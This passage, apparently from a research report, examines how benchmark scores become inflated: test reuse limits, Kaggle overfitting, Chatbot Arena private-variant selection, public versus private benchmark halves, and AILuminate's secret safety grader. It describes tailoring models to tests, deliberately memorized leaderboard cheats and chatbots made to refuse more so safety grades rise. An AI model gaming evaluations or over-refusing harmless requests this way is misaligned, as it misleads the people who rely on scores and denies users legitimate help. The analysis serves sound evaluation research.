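The tester could slow the leak by drawing fewer tasks, but the grades would become noisier. If scores on single tasks have variance σ², the average over *k* tasks has a variance of about σ²/*k*. With scores that run from 0 to 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3 between tasks, the choices look like this:

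| Tasks per round | Standard error of one grade | Limit on the loss after 10 rounds | Round in which the limit reaches *B* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.04*B* | 334th |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.36*B* | 34th |
| 100 | 0.03 | *B* (the formula gives 2*B*) | 4th |

With 100 tasks the grade is fairly precise, but the guarantee is gone in four rounds.

The actual loss may be far below the limit. In Truong and colleagues' 400-task simulation, the loss grew with every round, and faster when the tester drew more tasks, but it stayed below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 over 200 rounds. This held even with 32 tasks per round, where the formula gives no meaningful limit from the fifth round on. However, the formula assumes that the developer gives up its original beliefs slowly. A developer that gave more weight to what it had just seen would specialize sooner.

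Their remedy is to keep widening what the test covers. Each round, the tester looks for a neglected area, for example through user reports of failures or an audit of the languages and skills covered, and shifts a share ρ of the test toward it. Lessons from earlier rounds then go out of date, so the developer never has more than about *k*/ρ useful observations. With 10 tasks per round and ρ = 0.1, that is 100 observations, and the limit in the example stays at 0.36*B* however long testing continues. The test also moves closer to the true mix of important tasks, which reduces the harm a developer does by preparing for it. In the simulations with this correction, the loss rose at first and then declined. Replacing old tasks with new ones of the same kinds would not have this effect.

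Finding and adding new kinds of task is slow, however. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a well-known collection of language model benchmarks, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years. They also say that many benchmarks publish all their tasks by default and rarely update them, which was the worst combination in the simulations they ran.

### Little overfitting on Kaggle

In older evidence from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, overfitting was much rarer than the worst-case theorems allow. Kaggle splits each competition's test set into a public and a private part, usually at random. Competitors submit predictions for every item without knowing which part it belongs to. During the competition they see only their score on the public part, and the score on the private part decides who wins.

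*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) used this arrangement to measure overfitting in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. If competitors were fitting their entries to the public items, public scores should have kept rising while private scores stalled.

Roelofs and colleagues looked most closely at the 34 competitions scored by simple accuracy. Across all submissions, private accuracy rose in step with public accuracy in every competition but one, whose organizers confirmed a flaw in how they had divided the items. The researchers then checked the top 10% of submissions, which had probably adapted most to the public part. For these, the public and private scores still matched closely in two of the four largest competitions and differed by about one percentage point in the other two. In one of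 those two, the private scores were higher.

A stricter statistical test did find traces of overfitting. In many competitions, public and private accuracy differed by more than chance would explain, most often among the top submissions and least often among teams' first submissions. But the test wrongly assumes that submissions are independent, and with very large test sets it detects differences too small to matter. Where overfitting may have occurred, it typically changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. Most of the competitions with large differences had tiny test sets or a non-random split between public and private data. One had only 90 public items, and another drew all its data from seven people.

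Roelofs and colleagues concluded that their results "cast doubt on the standard narrative" about the danger of reusing test sets, and questioned whether limits on reuse make results more reliable. The study is good evidence that ordinary repeated testing does not quickly make a large hidden test unreliable. It is weaker evidence about what would happen without limits because, as Blum and Hardt report, Kaggle already restricted how often teams could submit and, to some extent, how precise the scores were.

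Two other features of Kaggle favored a good result. First, the private part decided the winner, so competitors who overfitted to the public part only hurt themselves. The same is true of a developer whose product must pass a private check after the public one, but not of a developer who can advertise the public score. Second, both parts came from the same source, so an entry tailored to the kinds of item in the competition would have done well on both, and the study could not detect such specialization.

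Later work gives some reason for caution in applying the result to current AI systems. Overfitting may be more common when software, rather than a person, searches for the best settings and reuses the same validation data throughout. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reports that about 40% of such searches showed overtuning, its term for this problem. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that the tasks on which developers train models may closely resemble those in a held-out test. Some platforms are used both to evaluate models and to train them. A model can then do well on hidden items it has never seen and still disappoint in real use.

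### Picking the best of many on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, is a website that ranks AI models by popular vote. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one, and a statistical method turns the votes into scores. The site has no fixed set of items to leak, because visitors keep writing new prompts. But developers could try out unreleased variants on the real test under anonymous labels, learn their scores in private and release only the one they liked best.

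*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) audited the site using records of two million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Between January and March 2025, the audit found 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories. Meta's total was 43 when a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images was included. The paper discloses that several of the auditors worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

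If a developer tests 27 equally good variants and publishes only the best score, that score will on average be about two standard errors too high, as in the opening example. The size of the standard error depends on how many votes each variant has received. To measure the effect of chance alone, Singh and colleagues entered the same Cohere model twice. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way. If these are 95% margins, the standard error is about 10 points, and the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 20 points too high on average.

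Their simulations suggest larger gains, but the paper's figures conflict. One passage gives about 100 points from 10 variants and another about 50 points from 20. The operators replied in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gain depends on how widely the variants' scores are assumed to vary, and that the auditors chose this value arbitrarily. They estimate that a developer who tests 50 variants gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage disappears as new votes come in. The highest score among 50 equally good variants is on average about 2.25 standard errors too high, so a gain of 11 points implies a standard error of about 5 points. The highest score among 27 would then be about 10 points too high. This is compatible with the 20 points mentioned above if Cohere's two entries had received fewer votes.

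Some of the gain from testing variants is real. Singh and colleagues also entered two different variants of a larger Cohere model, both candidates for release, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. The difference may partly reflect real quality. LMArena argued that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. It also rejected the charge of favoritism, saying that any developer could test variants under a policy it had published in March 2024, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself since the start of 2025.

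A higher score means a better product only to the extent that the votes represent quality in general. In the audit's one experiment on this question, Singh and colleagues trained models on mixtures with increasing shares of data from the site. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from the site's prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but did little for other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with a language model as judge, and so can't show what human voters would have preferred. The auditors chose it because its results have a 98.6% correlation with the site's. But a correlation among models that weren't trained for ArenaHard may not hold for models that were, so the objection is reasonable. The experiment does show that a developer can use data from the same source as a test to more than double its result on that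 test, with little improvement elsewhere.

Meta tailored its Llama 4 entry to the voters. Willison (2025) quotes the operators as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The operators then added the publicly released version as a separate entry.

The operators have since changed some rules. LMArena (2025) announced in May that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. It also promised to list retired models publicly and share all the votes behind the leaderboard. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), since September 18, 2025, any model that was tested anonymously before its release is marked "preliminary" until it has enough new votes. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026)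 adds that if a model appears on the leaderboard before its public release, the developer must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the two differ.

Singh and colleagues had asked for stronger measures. They wanted the operators to publish the score of every private variant and to set a public limit on the number of variants, for example three at a time. The operators did neither. Arena's most recent rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still let developers test several variants, with no fixed maximum, and receive the results privately, along with conversation data to help them improve their models. New votes gradually correct a score that was too high by luck, but not one that a developer raised by tailoring a model to Arena's voters, because the new voters probably have similar tastes.

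## Benchmarks with a public half and a private half

Unlike Chatbot Arena, most benchmarks are fixed lists of tasks. Some operators publish part of the list and keep the rest secret. They can then compare a model's results on the public tasks, which its developer could study, with its results on the secret ones. Competitors on Kaggle learned only their scores on the public part, whereas developers who download the public half of a benchmark get the tasks themselves, often with the answers, so they have much more to adapt to.

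### Measuring the difference

The calculation is a subtraction:

score gap = score on the public items − score on matched items that the operator never released

The score gap is the difference between two averages for one model, whereas the gap between a public version and a private gate consists of individual cases.

Two sets of tasks match if publication is the only difference between them that affects scores. Suppose a model solves 80% of 500 public tasks and 72% of 500 private ones. If the operator divided the tasks at random, the margin of error on the difference is about 5 points, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap of 8. If the operator divided them some other way, the private tasks may be harder. Every model would then show a gap, including models whose developers had never seen any of the tasks.

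Publishing half of a benchmark can raise scores in different ways. If the public items end up in the training data, the model may remember their answers, which helps only on the public half. A developer may also study the public items and train the model on thousands of new tasks of the same type. This helps on both halves if they match, so it leaves no gap between the scores.

| Effect of training | Public items | Matched private items | Other kinds of task |
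|---|---|---|---|
| The model memorizes public items | Score rises | Little change | Little change |
| The model gets better at this type of task | Score rises | Score rises | Little change |
| The model gets better in general | Score rises | Score rises | Score rises |

*GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026), a benchmark from Meta, includes a problem from which a developer could learn any of these things. A historian presents a letter dated October 1955 and asks where and when the meeting it mentions took place. The letterhead has a ZIP code, but the United States only introduced ZIP codes in 1963, so the letter is probably a forgery. Four leading models averaged 48% on this problem. Memorizing it would help a model only with this letter. A developer could also train a model on many documents with planted anachronisms, which would help it with similar problems in the private half. Training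 it to question doubtful premises of any kind would help with those problems and also make it more useful to its users. A private half made up of similar problems can't distinguish between the last two cases.

Operators can divide the tasks at random so that the two halves match, or check whether people find both halves equally difficult. They can also test models whose training ended before the public half was published. Any gap between those models' scores on the two halves must come from difficulty or chance, so an operator can subtract it from the gaps of later models.

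### Memorizing a whole leaderboard

In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) tested how well a model could score by memorization alone. They trained language models directly on the test items of HELM-lite, a set of ten public tests with an open leaderboard. All the models had fewer than 250 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of the leading models. In one version, each model trained on nine of the tests and then took all ten.

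A 139-million-parameter version of BART, an older language model, trained on nine tests and beat the best results on the May 1, 2025 leaderboard on all of them. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, it scored 87.0%, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 80.9%. On the test it had not trained on, it scored 0%, while the leader scored 97.2%. Even a version with 23 million parameters beat the leaders on eight of the nine tests.

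The experiment shows that a useless model can lead an open leaderboard. It does not estimate how often this happens, because Hasan and colleagues deliberately built models that cheat, and they say such training is unlikely to mirror typical use. The cheating would also be easy to notice. On the translation test, which measures how closely a translation's wording matches a reference, the larger BART scored 66, while the best model on the leaderboard scored 26. Most sentences have many good translations, so a system that had never seen the reference would rarely match it so closely.

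The experiment had no matched private half. The tenth test differed from the others in content, so its result doesn't show how BART would have done on newly written MMLU questions. A model this small would presumably have done badly.

### A private copy of a school math test

Evidence about ordinary practice must come from models built for ordinary use. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) used GSM8K, a set of 8,500 math problems, to examine such models in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. OpenAI had published GSM8K in 2021 without a private half, so Zhang and colleagues commissioned one.

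Writers for Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and runs benchmarks, looked at three GSM8K problems at a time and wrote new ones of similar difficulty without using language models. Reviewers cut the 2,108 drafts to 1,375. The final set, GSM1k, contains 1,250 of these, chosen so that their answers are about as large as those in GSM8K, because models make more mistakes with large numbers.

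Three checks compared the new problems with the old ones from GSM8K. When 19 people saw four old problems and a new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Another 14 people solved an average of 4.4 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 old ones, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier. Two early models trained on data from before GSM8K existed scored about the same on both sets. This last check is probably the weakest, because early models could solve few problems of either kind.

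The largest drop from GSM8K to GSM1k was 13 percentage points in the first version of the paper, from May 2024, and 8 in the latest, from November 2024. In both versions, models in the Phi and Mistral families did better on the public problems at almost every size, while the leading models of the time from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed little or no drop.

The leading models may have gotten these results because their developers kept test problems out of the training data more carefully, or because the models had become good enough at arithmetic that having seen the problems made no difference. Zhang and colleagues lean toward the second explanation because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

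A model whose score dropped could still have learned something. According to the first version of the paper, Phi-3 lost almost 10 points but still solved more than 68% of the new problems. Most of its public score therefore reflected real ability, though a buyer who relied on that score would have overestimated the model.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the cause by measuring how readily each model would reproduce the text of the GSM8K test problems, as a sign that it had been trained on them. Models that reproduced the text more readily tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.36 in the latest version of the paper. This supports contamination as part of the explanation, but some models did not fit the pattern. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but showed little sign of having been trained on the problems. Its developers had trained it with a system that rewarded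 correct reasoning steps, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this passed on information about how to solve GSM8K problems. The Llemma models had a few test problems in their training data but showed almost no drop.

Contamination is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a score gap. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a gap can also arise when developers collect training data that resembles the benchmark, or train several versions of a model and keep the one that scores best on it.

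### Two measurements from 2026 that seem to disagree

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 tasks that require outside tools such as search engines, databases and maps. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect language models to such tools. In one task, a model has to find a research paper's abstract and then look up the most successful campaigns in a company's advertising records. Experts listed the facts a correct answer should contain, and a model generally passes if it gets at least three quarters of them.

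Scale AI divided the tasks at random into 500 public and 500 private ones. For each public task, it released the prompt, the available tools, the list of facts and a worked solution. Bandi and colleagues report results from May 2026. Kimi K2.5 was the only model that did better on the private tasks, by 0.8 points. The largest gap in the other direction was 9.6 points. The gaps clustered by company:

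| Developer | Average score gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | +8.4 |
| Google | +5.2 |
| Anthropic | +4.8 |
| Developers of open models | +3.8 |

Bandi and colleagues treat gaps above 6 points as reasons for an audit, but not as evidence of contamination. For a model that passes 65% of the tasks, the margin of error on the gap is about 6 points. The results also contain less independent evidence than 20 models might suggest, because all the models faced the same division of tasks. If chance put more of the easy tasks in the public half, all of them benefited.

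Luck is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though. The 16 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have an average gap of about 6 points, which is about the most a random division would be likely to produce. A public half that was easier for everyone also wouldn't explain why OpenAI's models gained 3.6 points more than Anthropic's. Exposure to the public tasks could explain that difference, but so could a public half with more of the tasks that OpenAI's models handle well. Bandi and colleagues also used each company's recommended method for calling tools, and a method may suit some tasks better than others. More innocently, outsiders may find mistakes in the public answer lists, which the operator then corrects, while similar mistakes in the private half remain.

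All six OpenAI models, whose pass rates ranged from 44.5% (o3 Pro) to 75.3% (GPT-5.5), had gaps between 7.0 and 9.6 points. If exposure caused those gaps, models that finished training before the public release should not have them. The paper doesn't give the date of that release, so readers can't check this.

GIM produced a result that looks quite different. It has 820 problems, of which 615 are now public and 205 private. Patel and colleagues did not compare percentages directly. They used item response theory, a method from exam research that estimates a test taker's ability while allowing for the difficulty of each question. Their formula is

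*y* = *a*(*θ* − *b*) + *γ* + error.

- *y* is the model's score on a problem, converted to log odds.
- *θ* is the model's ability.
- *b* is the difficulty of the problem.
- *a* measures how sharply the problem separates strong models from weak ones.
- *γ* is the leniency of the grader, which is itself a language model.

They estimated *θ* separately from the public and the private problems for 47 configurations of 22 models. A configuration is a model with a particular setting, such as how long it may reason. The two estimates correlated at about 0.97. The median difference between them was 0.13, on a scale where about 3 units separate the weakest configuration from the strongest. The difference was above about 0.45 for one configuration in 20.

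This does not contradict MCP-Atlas, because Patel and colleagues tested every model before publishing any of the problems. No developer could have trained on the problems, so the result is a baseline for how much two halves differ when nobody has seen either.

The method also removes the kind of gap that MCP-Atlas reports. If GIM's public half had been easier for every model, the formula would have assigned those problems lower difficulties and left the ability estimates about equal. The high correlation doesn't rule out such a shared advantage either, since it would be just as high if all the models gained the same amount on one half. The difficulty values will be more useful from now on because they date from before publication. If later models all do better on the public problems, the comparison will show it.

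GIM's baseline is noisier than the paper suggests. An appendix describes the median difference between the public and private estimates as well below the typical error for a single model, but the margin of error on most full estimates is only about 0.05. The private problems make up a quarter of the total, so an estimate from them alone should have a margin about twice as large, and the difference between the public and private estimates should have a margin of about 0.12. The median difference is 0.13. Patel and colleagues plan to review any future model whose difference is more than twice its standard error. By this rough calculation, that rule would have flagged about half of the configurations in a test where contamination was impossible. The stated margins are probably too narrow, because the paper's calculation counts five graders' scores for the same answer as separate evidence although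 the graders mostly agree.

The two benchmarks differ in other ways that affect how much a developer could gain from the public half. A GIM problem is a single question with a written answer. An MCP-Atlas task takes several steps, and its worked solution shows which tools to call and in what order, so a developer can learn more from each public example. MCP-Atlas also depends on live services that change over time. Because of these differences, comparing the two results can't isolate the effect of publication.

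### When the halves come from different places

SWE-bench Pro tests how well models make changes to real software. It has well-known public and private scores, but the two sets of tasks come from different kinds of code. According to Scale Labs, the research arm of Scale AI, the 731 public tasks come from open-source projects, while the 276 tasks in the main private set come from the internal code of 18 startups. These kinds of code can differ in style, documentation and difficulty, and models have probably been trained on far more open-source code.

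Scale AI drew the public set from projects whose licenses require anyone who builds on the code to share the result on the same terms, hoping this would discourage AI companies from training on that code.

When Scale AI launched *SWE-Bench Pro* in 2025, it reported that Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% on the public tasks and 17.8% on the startups' tasks. In October 2026, according to the software vendor Morph, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led both of Scale AI's leaderboards with 61.5% and 51.5%.

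| | Public tasks | Startups' tasks | Difference | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, 2025 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 points | about 5 points |
| Muse Spark 1.1, October 2026 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 points | about 7 points |

These figures are not good evidence that developers have increasingly tailored their models to the public set. The difference seems to have doubled, but the change of 5 points has a margin of error of about 9. Relative to the public score, the difference shrank. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22% lower on the startups' tasks than on the public set, and Muse Spark 1.1 scored 16% lower.

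The software around a model can affect its score more than whether the tasks are public or private. Morph also lists a company-reported score of 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5. Several of the strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had no entry on either of Scale AI's boards. Subtracting a private score on Scale AI's board from a company's own public score would give a large gap even if the developer had done nothing wrong.

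Defects in the tasks can have a similar effect. OpenAI found that scores on an older benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, were no longer meaningful because of design faults and contamination, and it recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Hanks reports in *SWE-bench Pro* that OpenAI later audited that benchmark's public tasks too and withdrew the recommendation. Scale AI released a validated public set of 642 tasks on September 22, 2026. If an operator repairs only the public half, the two halves match less well, and scores on them may diverge for that reason alone.

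Comparing scores on the two halves is also almost useless when models solve very few tasks, because the gap can't be larger than the public score. This was true of ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether models can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Patel and colleagues cite results from March 2026 in which people solved all of the tasks and the leading models solved fewer than 1%. The same problem arises when models solve nearly everything in both halves.

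Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, propose a way to get private tests without keeping them secret for long. Every six months, their software builds a new test from recent research papers. Models have to put shuffled sentences in order, fill in missing ones or choose the correct continuation. The researchers use each test once and then publish it. For a public score *P* and a private score *C* in the same subject, their measure of overestimation is

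2(*P* − *C*)/(*P* + *C*).

This measure is the score gap divided by the average of the two scores, or about 0.29 for scores of 80% and 60%. Using new papers makes contamination unlikely, but the tests still require different skills. One involves solving math problems and the other putting the sentences of a math paper in order, and a model may be better at one of them through no fault of the developer.

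Liang and colleagues also want to detect what they call biased overtraining, where a developer improves a model in the fields that benchmarks cover and neglects the rest. They measure how widely a model's scores vary among private tests in different fields, which a score gap between matched public and private halves doesn't show. But wide variation doesn't prove gaming. A company that sells a programming assistant has good reason to neglect other fields, though it misleads people if it presents the model as good at everything.

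### Whether public gains carry over

An honest developer can learn a good deal from public tasks. With MCP-Atlas, a developer can compare a failed attempt with the worked solution and find the step that went wrong. Bandi and colleagues sorted about 6,900 failures into 11 types and found that 63% came from errors of understanding or reasoning and 37% from errors in using the tools. Stopping before the task was finished accounted for 41% of GPT-5.4's failures and 36% of Claude Opus 4.6's, but less than 4% for each of their successors, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The newer models' remaining errors more often lay in how they combined the information they had found. Bandi and colleagues don't say whether public tasks helped the companies fix the early stopping, but a developer could use such tasks to find this sort of fault.

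GIM's public problems give similar help. Most have separate criteria, typically six, so a developer can see which parts of an answer failed. Because the two halves agree closely, a developer could also have estimated a model's private result quite well from the public problems alone, at least before publication.

Developers in specialized fields may benefit more, because they have fewer other ways to test their products. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) presents a benchmark of Thai law with a secret test of 500 questions and a public set with the same structure. The test covers 17 areas of law about equally, so the developer of a legal assistant can use the public set to find the areas where the assistant is weak. However, the benchmark's answers come from real court decisions, which may have been in a model's training data even though its developer has never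 seen the test.

The MCP-Atlas results allow a rough check of whether progress extends to the private half. Both halves have 500 tasks, so a model's private score equals its overall score minus half its score gap. GPT-5.1 passed 50.1% of all tasks and GPT-5.5 passed 75.3%, a rise of 25.2 points. Since both had gaps between 7.0 and 9.6 points, the private score must have risen by 23.9 to 26.5 points. Almost all of the progress therefore carried over to tasks that OpenAI had not seen.

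On SWE-bench Pro, scores on the startups' private tasks have risen 33.7 points, from Claude Opus 4.1's result at launch to 51.5%, while scores on the public tasks have risen 38.8 points. Memorizing public tasks could not have produced the private gain. Better models may not explain all of it either, because Hanks attributes part of the rise in scores to other causes.

Patel and colleagues cite similar evidence from a larger group of benchmarks. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 benchmarks and found that scores on nearly half had become too high to separate the best models. Keeping the test set private did not make this less likely. If memorized answers were the main reason for rising scores, private tests should have stayed useful for longer.

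Together, these results make it unlikely that memorization explains most of the leading models' recent progress. They are much weaker evidence that public tasks caused the progress, because models improved at almost everything over the same period and there was no comparison group of developers without the public tasks. Gains on a private half also don't rule out narrow training, as the experiment with Chatbot Arena's data showed for a test built from the same source.

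### The missing comparison

To find out what publication does, an operator would have to measure the score gap on the same division of tasks before and after releasing one half:

effect of exposure = score gap after publication − score gap before publication

If models that finished training before the release score an average of 5 points higher on the public half than on the private half, and later models score 9 points higher, the estimated effect of exposure is about 4 points. Subtracting the earlier gap removes any lasting difference in difficulty between the halves. However, the later models may also have improved most at a kind of task that is slightly more common in the public half, so the operator would need to compare many models from several companies.

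None of the papers above reports this comparison for a single benchmark. GIM comes closest, since Patel and colleagues have pre-publication results and a fixed difficulty value for every problem. They need only repeat the measurement with models trained after the 2026 release. For MCP-Atlas, Bandi and colleagues could sort the models by whether their training ended before or after the public release. Scale AI has reserved another set of SWE-bench Pro tasks for such checks. According to its *SWE-Bench Pro* project page, these tasks come from 12 software projects, separate from the 11 behind the public tasks, so the reserved set would still need a baseline from before publication.

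If the gap between public and private scores stayed the same after publication, that would remove much of the concern about memorized answers, but not the concern about narrow training. To measure how much the public tasks helped developers, an operator could publish examples for a random selection of task categories, then compare progress on private tasks between categories with published examples and those without.

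## What safety testers publish and what they keep secret

MCP-Atlas and GIM score public and private tasks in the same way, so only the tasks differ. The practice tests for AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark for chatbots, can differ from the official test in the prompts, the grader or both, so a practice result can mislead a developer for more than one reason. MLCommons has described these arrangements in unusual detail.

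### AILuminate's four tests

MLCommons offers four versions of the benchmark:

| Test | Prompts | Who can see the prompts | Grader | Can developers publish the results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200 | Anyone | Open, such as Meta's Llama Guard | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000 | Developers who request them | Open | No |
| Online practice | 12,000 | Developers who request them | Secret | No |
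| Official | 12,000 | Confidential | Secret | Yes |

After a demo or practice test, developers can see how the grader classified each answer. After the official test, they receive only a report with an overall grade and a grade for each of the 12 hazard categories.

MLCommons gives conflicting accounts of where the demo prompts come from. Its page for technical users calls them a random 10% of the official test, but its FAQ, *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, describes them as 10% of the practice set. MLCommons repeated the FAQ's account when it released the prompts, and Ghosh and colleagues give the same account in the technical paper. The page for technical users is probably wrong, since otherwise MLCommons would have published a tenth of its secret test.

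The same page lists 12,000 prompts for online practice and describes them as about half of the full set, which is correct if the full set means all 24,000 practice and official prompts.

### How well practice predicts the official grade

MLCommons expects that offline practice will usually "broadly have the same statistical performance" as official testing. It calls online practice a very close approximation to the official test.

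The claim is well founded as far as the prompts are concerned. Ghosh and colleagues drew the practice and official sets at random from the same pool, with 1,000 prompts per hazard category in each. If 1% of a chatbot's answers break the rules, chance alone would rarely make its results on the two sets differ by more than 0.25 percentage points overall, or about 0.9 points in a single category.

The demo set, with 1,200 prompts, is much less precise. The same chatbot could easily score between 0.4% and 1.6% on it. The top grade, "Excellent", requires a rate of bad answers no higher than 0.1%, which allows only one on the demo set. A chatbot with twice the permitted rate would earn that grade about 30% of the time on the demo set, but less than 1% of the time on 12,000 prompts.

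Changing the grader could affect a result much more than changing the prompts. The secret grader combines several models, some of which MLCommons fine-tuned for this benchmark, while a developer practicing offline uses an open model that may apply a somewhat different policy. MLCommons (2026) cites research by Messing in which disagreement between graders over individual items accounted for 44% to 61% of the variance in safety evaluations.

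Ghosh and colleagues don't report how often Llama Guard, or any other open grader, agrees with the secret one, and they don't compare practice and official scores for any chatbot. MLCommons doesn't give these figures in its descriptions of the four tests either. Without them, developers can't tell how many false passes and false fails to expect from offline practice, or even whether it is stricter than the official test. The secret grader tends to mark safe answers as unsafe, which suggests that offline practice may be more lenient, but that depends on the open grader's own errors. Ghosh and colleagues are also inconsistent about this tendency, since an appendix to their paper lists a reliably low rate of wrongly rejected answers among the safeguards.

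Most of the grades compare a chatbot with a reference system, so a developer who practices offline needs to run the reference models through the open grader too. Suppose the secret grader flags 2% of the reference system's answers as violations and the open grader flags only 1%. If the open grader flags 1.8% of the chatbot's answers, the chatbot looks "Good" against the official 2%. But with the same grader for both, it has 1.8 times as many violations as the reference system, which is only "Fair".

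MLCommons could measure how closely its practice and official tests agree without revealing any official prompts. The offline and online practice tests use different graders on what appear to be the same prompts, so comparing their results would isolate the effect of the grader. MLCommons keeps the answers from online tests to check its grader's accuracy, and it could also run Llama Guard, the offline grader, on them. Comparing the online practice test with the official test would isolate the effect of the prompts, including any overfitting to the practice set.

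But the second comparison would need a baseline. Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned the secret grader on chatbots' answers to practice prompts, so it may grade those answers more accurately than answers to official prompts. If it marks fewer safe answers as unsafe on the practice prompts, official results will look worse even for developers who never trained on the practice set.

Outsiders would have trouble making these comparisons. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* prohibit publishing any demo or practice result, and developers must label such results as unofficial even in internal messages. The ban protects customers from companies that would advertise a practice grade. Read literally, it also stops developers from pooling their practice and official results to see how well one predicts the other. MLCommons invites developers to contact it if the two grades differ significantly,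 so it may know of such cases, but it gives no count.

### Rules that are hard to enforce

MLCommons asks developers not to train on the practice prompts, because this would make them useless for predicting the official result. It also forbids broader preparation for the test. For example, Ghosh and colleagues say developers may not study the topics in the hazard categories and tune a chatbot to refuse questions about them selectively. Even an accidental violation can lead to a permanent ban.

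To catch violations, MLCommons relies partly on technical measures and partly on declarations from developers. In the appendix, Ghosh and colleagues list the safeguards they adopted, including a license that bans training on the sample prompts. They didn't adopt signed agreements containing the same ban, or marker data that would show whether a model had trained on the prompts. But the demo set's Creative Commons license contains no such ban, and MLCommons only discourages training on the set.

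AILuminate also measures only whether answers are hazardous, not whether they are useful. MLCommons concedes that a chatbot could do well while producing nothing useful, though it expects this to be rare. A milder version of the problem is more likely. If a developer responds to failures on the practice test by making the chatbot refuse more often, its results will improve on both the practice and official tests, so even a perfect match between them wouldn't show that the product had improved. Showing that would require measuring how often the chatbot refuses harmless requests.

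The secret prompts also become less useful with age. MLCommons (2026) reports that AILuminate scored 75 out of 100 for longevity on BenchRisk, a framework for judging benchmarks, compared with a median of 5 across 26 benchmarks. MLCommons calls BenchRisk independent, but the framework seems to have developed from the list of safeguards in AILuminate's own technical paper. The score reflects the precautions an operator has taken, so it doesn't show how well the prompts have lasted.

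MLCommons accepts that AILuminate will still degrade and plans to replace prompts when they stop distinguishing between chatbots. Comparing results on old and new prompts would be a better test of degradation. Ghosh and colleagues list this comparison among their safeguards but give no results from it.

### Secret items and a published design

AILuminate already comes close to what Truong and colleagues recommend for AI benchmarks in general, which is to keep the content secret and publish the design. They reached this view after comparing five tests:

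| Test | Test items | What the operator publishes | Trust in the operator, as rated by Truong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | Live questions are secret | Detailed specifications and studies of validity | Not rated |
| NIST face recognition | Images are secret, often even after the test | Protocols, results and analyses of errors | High |
| SEAL, from Scale AI | Questions and thresholds are secret | General method and broad topics | Moderate |
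| Chatbot Arena | Visitors keep writing new prompts | Ranking method and voting data | Medium to high |
| HELM, from Stanford | Almost all are public | Almost everything, including the models' answers | High |

The ratings are judgments, and six of the seven people who made them work at Stanford, which also runs HELM. Still, of the two most trusted operators, NIST and HELM, one hides its test items and the other publishes them. Neither is a business, so trust may depend more on who runs a test than on how much they reveal.

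Truong and colleagues use the SAT as their main precedent. The College Board publishes studies of how well scores predict college grades, so a university can judge the exam without seeing next month's questions. They point out that AI testers need even stricter secrecy, because human candidates remember and pass on only a little of what they see, unlike the owner of a commercial model.

The precedent is weaker on evidence that the test works. Universities find out within a few years whether students with high scores do well, and NIST can usually establish whether two photographs show the same person. Safety testers have no comparable way to check their results, because whether a chatbot's reply is unsafe depends on a policy, and most harm from chatbots happens where testers can't observe it. Ghosh and colleagues had 15 volunteers check whether samples of the prompts were realistic, but they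 report no study of whether chatbots with better grades do less harm in use. Publishing a design in the full sense Truong and colleagues intend would require such evidence.

Their proposal is also unclear about scoring. They want operators to publish the scoring criteria as part of the design, but they count the rule for combining results as content and would keep thresholds secret. They are cautious because developers who know Chatbot Arena's fixed ranking formula can optimize for it. AILuminate's operators publish both the formula and the thresholds but hide the grader, the part a developer could gain most from knowing about. This seems reasonable for a safety test, since buyers can't interpret a "Good" without knowing what it stands for, and developers can only do well on a simple count of violations if the grader finds fewer of them.

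Truong and colleagues acknowledge that some would go further in either direction. Advocates of full openness argue that hidden material can conceal bias and favors those with privileged access, and that operators should counter contamination by constantly adding new items. Advocates of full secrecy reply that large models can memorize almost anything, so accuracy matters more than reproducibility.

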